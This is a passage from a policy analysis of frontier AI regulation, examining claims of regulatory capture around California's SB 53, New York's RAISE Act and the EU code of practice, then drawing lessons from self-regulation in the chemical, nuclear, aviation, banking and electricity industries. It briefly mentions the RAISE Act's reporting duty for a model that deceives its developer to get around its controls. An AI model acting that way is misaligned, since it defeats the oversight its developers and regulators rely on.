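- **New Mexico** upheld a similar reference to the latest edition of the same guide in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996).
- **Texas** weighs eight factors, including whether the private body has a financial interest that conflicts with its public role. In 1997 its Supreme Court struck down the powers of a cotton growers' foundation that taxed farmers to fight boll weevils.
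- **California** asks whether the legislature has settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse.

California's approach matters most, because Governor Newsom's advisers want the state to set baseline standards for frontier AI. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles, including future changes. Alhambra was protected because Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters and so had no reason to set wages too high. An AI standards body run by developers would have an incentive to set weak limits, because its members would have to obey them. If California wanted to follow future editions of such a body's standards, it would be much safer to have a state agency approve each one.

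## Is there evidence that AI companies have captured the rulemaking?

A company can shape a rule without legal power over it by persuading the officials who write it. AI companies and their trade groups have clearly influenced the rules on frontier AI, and late changes to the California and New York laws moved towards what industry groups wanted. This does not prove capture, because nobody has shown who asked for most of the changes, and some of the records that could settle the question are secret.

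### A demanding test

According to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They expect anyone who alleges capture to:

- state what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for critics to challenge
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
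- show that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A company's benefiting from a rule doesn't prove capture, because a rule that serves the public may suit the company too. A motive doesn't prove it either. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder in which the victim had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel would be a reason to question the son, but not enough to convict him. They admit that such a strict test may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, comes closest to passing, but they find the proof incomplete even there.

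In the classic theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies use strict rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. Either kind can be weak, leaving the public still better off with the rule than without it, or so strong that the government should scrap the rule or start again.

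The test is easier to apply to agencies than to legislatures. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest. An agency that later ignores those statutes can be judged against them, but there is no such benchmark for legislators who are still writing a statute. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected officials is less likely to count as capture, since voters have some control over them.

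Companies can influence officials in several ways:

- **Money:** they can pay lobbyists, donate to politicians, or spend against politicians who oppose them.
- **Information:** they can choose which facts officials see and which problems they discuss.
- **Personnel:** they can hire former officials, and their own staff can move into government.
- **Shared outlook:** officials may come to think like the industry because they have similar backgrounds, know its executives or admire them.

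### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is the most direct study of these channels in AI. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry influences policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

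| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of AI executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The experts' concern about agenda-setting applies to safety frameworks. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois later built their laws around such frameworks.

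Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews cannot show how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many experts thought a channel of influence was important, not how often it changed a rule. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on what the public interest was. All the interviews took place before California's legislature voted on its first frontier AI bill.

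Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) looked for one kind of information capture, in which companies gain influence by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses provided less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. But they counted citations and did not measure whether comments changed the rules. Also, a company with private access to officials may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

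In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles and called for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. However, their categories include alleged breaches of copyright or labour law and arguments that regulation stifles innovation, both of which can occur without any change to a rule. They acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

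Industry influence can also improve a rule. *Regulatory capture and quality* formally models both lobbying that reduces a policymaker's uncertainty and lobbying that only wins favours. In the model, companies produce more information when they have a chance of influencing the result, so shutting them out completely is not always best.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The clearest match between a company's request and a change to a bill comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In a letter that July, Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to narrow the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. Wiener made both changes in August. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected.

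Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less of companies from the start. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that it did not make developers liable for harm caused by their models. It also did not require them to be able to shut a model down. Wiener's office said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field".

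The bill then became stricter before it became weaker. In July 2025 an Assembly committee voted 9–0 to advance it after adding compulsory outside audits, despite objections from the industry (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). Legislators took the audits out in early September. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists other late changes:

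- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model unless it caused physical harm.
- Companies could remove trade secrets from their safety reports.

Legislators also made confidential the companies' assessments of risks from internal use, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee recorded that TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

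It is much harder to find out who asked for each change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical help, and Wiener spoke with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The legislature also refused to release its correspondence, which California's open records law allows it to keep secret.

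Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* cites a Politico report that lawmakers changed the bill to let companies disclose less detailed information, partly because the industry wanted it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the audits were removed shortly after two groups opposed to AI regulation launched. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that either group caused the removal.

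SB 53 therefore meets part of the test, because the industry lobbied for a weaker bill and the text moved towards the industry's position. But apart from the change Politico reported, no good evidence links a particular request to a particular edit. Some of the edits also have a plausible public purpose, since publishing details of a company's security could help an attacker. Removing the audits is harder to defend on practical grounds, because the committee had already delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

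### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 over the objections of technology groups, which then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure*). A representative of Tech:NYC, the local industry association, told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill to be more like California's law, SB 53. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53 (Axios, 2025, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*).

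The table compares the text that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with Hochul's proposal and the final law.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
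| Theft of a model | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if it causes death or injury | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important change was the removal of the June text's ban, which would have let the state argue that Company B's 15-point model was too dangerous to release, whatever the company had promised in its framework. The state can only hold Company B to that framework under the final law.

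Tech:NYC got much of what it had asked for, and its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. But Hochul may not have been following the group's instructions. Lapowsky (2025) reported in Transformer that people who had seen the proposal said it went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Hochul herself said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Similar laws in different states also make compliance easier, which is a legitimate reason to copy one.

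Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, co-hosted an event with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. The donations don't show otherwise, and because she took money from both sides, they don't explain why one side did better.

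The legislature also won some concessions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislators with restoring the 72-hour deadline, requiring more detailed frameworks and creating a new state office. The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment requires the largest developers to register with that office and pay its costs. It also lowers the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50, which broadens the law in that respect.

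Most incidents that companies must report under the final law have already caused deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in losses. But a company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it described the new reporting rules as applying only after people die, suffer injuries or lose a billion dollars.

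The RAISE Act comes closer than SB 53 to passing the test. Critics can cite the version that legislators passed in June as their statement of the public interest, and the newspaper reported that 73 of 79 letters to legislators and 84% of New Yorkers in polls supported the bill. The text then moved towards a position an industry group had publicly stated. It is harder to show that industry caused the change, because an elected governor with reasons of her own proposed it and the legislature agreed. If this was capture, it was the weak, corrosive kind, since New York still has more oversight than it would with no law.

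### The EU code of practice

Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts diluted the EU code until its protections for human rights were optional. The texts partly support this claim. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks, but discrimination is not one of the four risks that the final code requires companies to address. Companies must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide that none needs further work.

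Birhane and colleagues do not name a company that asked for this change. The final code also kept provisions that developers had reason to dislike, including outside evaluations and the AI Office's access to unredacted frameworks. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code still went too far.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The Commission had openly planned these workshops, so the developers did have special access. But consulting them also made sense, because they would have to run the tests. To show that the access led to capture, the groups would need to connect what developers said in the workshops to later changes in the text.

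An expert told Wei and colleagues that AI companies and their representatives had 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023. This commonly cited figure suggests that industry had much better access than other groups while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It does not show who changed the code, because drafting of the code did not begin until 2024.

The case for capture is weaker here than in New York. The compulsory list got shorter, but nobody has matched that change to a company's request, and the largest company that openly objected did not get the code it wanted.

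### Lobbying and election spending

The industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

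Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), had more than $100 million in backing. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into two other super PACs. Leading the Future ran advertisements against Bores's congressional campaign months before the primary, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. Someone who had seen Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably "scared her", but this person was describing a gut reaction.

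The AI industry's campaign spending did not produce the results its backers wanted in the November 2026 elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, groups in favour of safety rules had done well, and strong federal legislation had become much more likely. In California, both Newsom and his successor now want the state to set its own safety standards.

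These results are good evidence that the industry does not control the politics of AI. They are weaker evidence about what happened in 2025, because politicians may give in to a threat of spending even if the spending later proves ineffective. Voters also had many reasons to choose a candidate, and AI does not seem to have decided most races.

### People who change jobs

Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, is the clearest example of a former official lobbying for a company. He later joined the French AI company Mistral as a co-founder and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act, according to Wei and colleagues. In the United States, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums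 on AI. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft changed any rules.

The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues discloses that six of its contributors have changed jobs. Two are now at AI companies, one is in California's government, and three joined a research institute or a philanthropic funder. People often make such moves in small fields, because few others have the relevant expertise. The disclosures don't include why anyone moved or when they began discussing a new job, so they can't show that a prospective employer affected the report.

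The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much these moves mattered in early 2024. Some expected them to become more common once companies had to comply with binding rules, since a person who had helped write a rule would know how to interpret it and whom to call. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring officials to wait before working for companies they have regulated, though this would make it harder to recruit people with technical skills.

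### When companies ask for regulation

AI companies often disagree about regulation, so it is misleading to treat them as a single interest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes the two companies as giving it soft support. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it.

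Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly favour AI regulation are much less supportive in private. A company can also stay quiet while its trade association argues on its behalf. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Its support for stricter rules in 2026 suggests that its position has changed, but legislators will learn more from its comments on specific bills.

Companies may also support regulation because it hurts their rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may have to rely on dominant companies for expertise, which gives those companies a chance to shape the rules. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this description because it was based on the leading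 companies' own practices.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has been the most forceful in accusing AI companies of capturing the rulemaking. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that state regulation was damaging start-ups. He also used the term "regulatory capture" for Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026, which would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

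In 2025 Amodei replied that Anthropic depended on start-ups as customers and had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53. The exemption is strong evidence that SB 53 was not meant to keep out start-ups, and the RAISE Act amendments created the same exemption in New York. A company trying to use these laws against start-ups would have wanted them to cover smaller companies. The laws could still burden a mid-sized competitor more than Anthropic.

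Sacks's charge also fails part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic did try to influence SB 53, spending $200,000 on lobbying, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But Sacks would also have to show that the law serves Anthropic at the public's expense, and publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Amodei's later plan isn't law, so it cannot yet be a case of capture.

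The later plan deserves more suspicion than SB 53. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic down, but it might also protect the company's lead if competitors had to wait as well. That would depend partly on whether a company that was catching up had to wait as long as the leader.

Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors that make them, including Andreessen Horowitz, which has funded campaigns against AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss add that people who allege capture often want to abolish rules that could be repaired. For example, if Congress thought Amodei's waiting period would favour Anthropic, it could set a shorter wait for companies that were behind and have an agency without ties to any developer decide which companies those were.

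## What happened when other industries wrote or checked their own safety rules?

Most frontier AI rules are too new for anyone to measure their effect on safety. The chemical, nuclear, aviation, banking and electricity industries have relied on private rules or checks for much longer, and researchers and official inquiries have studied the results.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry was already falling, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

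*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but had never done so for breaking the codes.

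King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law, and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility against others of its size in the same line of business:

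*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions*

Companies with high scores for their sector were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate depended only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were cautious about concluding that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

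Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. The comparison with non-members was essential because toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

King and Lenox think some companies joined for the good reputation and then did little to earn it. The association could not easily stop them, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. It could also serve its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution.

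Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which account for companies choosing whether to join, are worse for the programme on pollution and better on accidents. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow leak usually does not.

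From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. King had argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme even if its waste is not falling.

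Responsible Care resembles the White House and Seoul commitments on AI. Its codes left the level of safety to each company, as California's SB 53 does, but SB 53 adds a public penalty. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, so poor performers are easier to spot. But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required every sizeable factory to report its emissions in the same units. AI developers do not have to report anything comparable, so a safety framework that had no effect could go undetected for years.

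### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania convinced American nuclear utilities that a bad accident at any one plant could ruin them all. In December 1979, the same year as the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an in-depth account of the utilities' response, Rees judges their self-regulation a surprising success.

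The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a federal inquiry that considered in 2011 whether oil companies should copy INPO, described its inspections. Each plant had one every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. Some were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from other utilities.
2. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
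3. At an annual conference, INPO's president revealed every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.
4. The utilities' mutual insurance company looked at the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums.

The insurer also required plants to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO could pay its inspectors as much as the industry paid its own experts, which government agencies usually cannot do. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million.

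INPO has no legal power over nuclear plants, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does. In the 1980s, both put pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner did not respond adequately. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that INPO had leaked damaging information to the NRC to bring this about.

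The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2007) put median output above 91% of that maximum and reported that most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. The gains have lasted. A newer INPO account, included in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), gives a median output above 93%.

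These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. They come from INPO, and because every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare with. The chemical industry's figures would also have looked impressive without such a comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from the NRC tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island and from operators gaining experience.

INPO's inspections have not prevented every serious failure. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose owner was an INPO member, found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, which keeps radioactive material from escaping. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island and examined why the NRC had failed to prevent it.

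INPO keeps its inspection reports secret so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this also keeps safety information from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It did find that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

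The NRC may now be relying more heavily on the industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO membership is voluntary, and several start-ups planning new types of reactor were reluctant to join. One said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

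AI researchers often look to nuclear power for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that research on domestic safety regulation is quite optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The incentive created by a shared reputation also carries over to AI to some extent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a disaster caused by one AI company could turn public anger on all of them.

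The conditions that gave INPO its influence are mostly missing in AI. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, and that the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No federal agency can shut down an AI model as the NRC can shut down a reactor, and no mutual insurer makes AI companies accept inspection. Frontier developers are also direct rivals. If Google lent engineers to inspect the safety of OpenAI's product, they might also learn how to build a better one. The oil spill commission identified the same problem for drilling companies, whose technology varied more than that of nuclear plants.

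### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking. The oil spill commission cited these employees in 2011 as an example of industry self-policing.

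Boeing had recently gained more control over the arrangement. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who reported directly to the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in this part of Boeing, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, which was developing the aircraft. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

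The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing originally limited each movement of the tail surface to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

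The evidence on delegation comes from investigations after the crashes, not from comparing aircraft certified in different ways. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had examined it properly. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result potentially catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

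However, ending delegation would not have solved everything. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived government engineers as well. The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, it let the aircraft keep flying despite estimating that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Delegation was also in place between February 2009 and April 2018, when no passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

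Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who certify large aircraft on its behalf.
- It may not delegate work on a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.
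- Company supervisors who interfere with these employees can face penalties.

An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate against employees. A month earlier, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing fault rather than a certification failure, so it is weak evidence about whether the 2020 reforms worked.

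The late change to MCAS closely resembles what may happen in AI when a company alters a model after testing it and then relies on the old results. The Midas Project suspected Google of doing this with Gemini 3 Deep Think. But Boeing's engineers were applying government rules, and the FAA could take back the delegated work or ground the aircraft, whereas American AI companies mostly apply their own rules. Dario Amodei's proposal to regulate AI as the FAA regulates aircraft would therefore greatly increase government power, even if the AI regulator delegated as much as the FAA did. The regulator would also need engineers who could tell when a company had left something out.

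### Banks' own estimates of risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. International rules known as Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank use its own models to help calculate how much capital it needed, once supervisors had approved the models. The bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, then entered this into a formula set by regulators.

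A small change in the estimate could save a bank a lot of capital. For a €100 million loan to a company with no credit rating, the standard rules generally required €8 million. With typical assumptions about the loan, the basic formula gave these results:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 2% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |

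A bank that put the chance at 0.5% when it was really 1% would therefore hold about a quarter less capital than it should.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks got these estimates right. German banks moved their loans onto the models in stages, so the researchers could compare them with loans that were still under the standard rules during the same period. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, although banks held less capital against them. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

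The financial crisis began soon after the rules took effect, which could explain why defaults were higher than anyone expected. *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), the final version of the study, also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it, which the crisis does not explain. This is good evidence that incentives affected the estimates, though it comes from one country and does not show that every bank underreported risk deliberately.

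The rules also affected competition. In an earlier draft, Behn and colleagues found that large banks needed less capital because they could afford to build models, and took business from smaller banks that stayed on the standard rules. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. International regulators kept the models but agreed in 2017 to limit how much they could lower capital requirements. Once the change is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

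The United States had a worse experience with large investment banks. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary programme that, according to the oil spill commission, delegated risk assessment to the banks themselves. Bear Stearns and others failed to assess how badly a fall in house prices could hurt them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

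AI companies have a similar incentive when they test their own models. Suppose a model really raises novices' success at the laboratory task by 15 points, above Company A's limit of 10, but a weak test measures only 8. The company can then release the model without breaking its rule. It can get that result without cheating if it just stops improving the test once the model passes.

The German study also depended on having actual defaults to compare with the banks' predictions. Researchers could make that comparison because thousands of companies borrow money and some default every year. Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk in the same way without waiting for catastrophes. An outsider could rerun Company A's test with more effort, but this would only show whether the company had measured the model's abilities properly, not whether 10 points was a safe limit.

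### Electricity standards before and after the 2003 blackout

American and Canadian power companies share grids, so a fault at one company can cut off another's customers. After a blackout affected about 30 million people in 1965, the industry set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write operating standards. Companies were supposed to follow them, but NERC could not fine those that didn't. By the late 1990s NERC itself wanted legislation to make the standards compulsory.

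Congress had still not made NERC's reliability standards compulsory when an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, on 14 August 2003. Its operators did not realise they were losing power lines, several of which had sagged into trees the company had not trimmed. The failure spread and cut off about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found at least seven violations of NERC's standards, by FirstEnergy and the organisation that coordinated the region's grid. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties.

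Congress did so in 2005. Under the new system:

1. NERC drafts a standard, and the industry and other interested groups vote on it. NERC's independent board then decides whether to adopt it.
2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text.
3. If there is a gap, FERC can order NERC to write a standard on that subject.
4. NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and can impose fines, which FERC can review. FERC can also penalise companies itself. The law originally allowed up to $1 million per violation per day.

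In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards the industry sent it and ordered changes to 56 of the 83. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay a $25 million penalty after a blackout in 2008.

FERC can also get a standard quickly by ordering one. After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. FERC approved the standard about eight months after the order.

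Rules to protect power plants from cold weather took far longer. In February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down plants in Texas and the Southwest. FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but the industry produced a voluntary guideline. Ten years later, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved compulsory standards that August. In 2023 it approved a stronger standard, but objected that it was too vague about when owners could exempt themselves by declaring that a technical or commercial constraint kept them from complying. FERC ordered more clarifications in 2024 and approved a third version in September 2025, more than 14 years after the first freeze.

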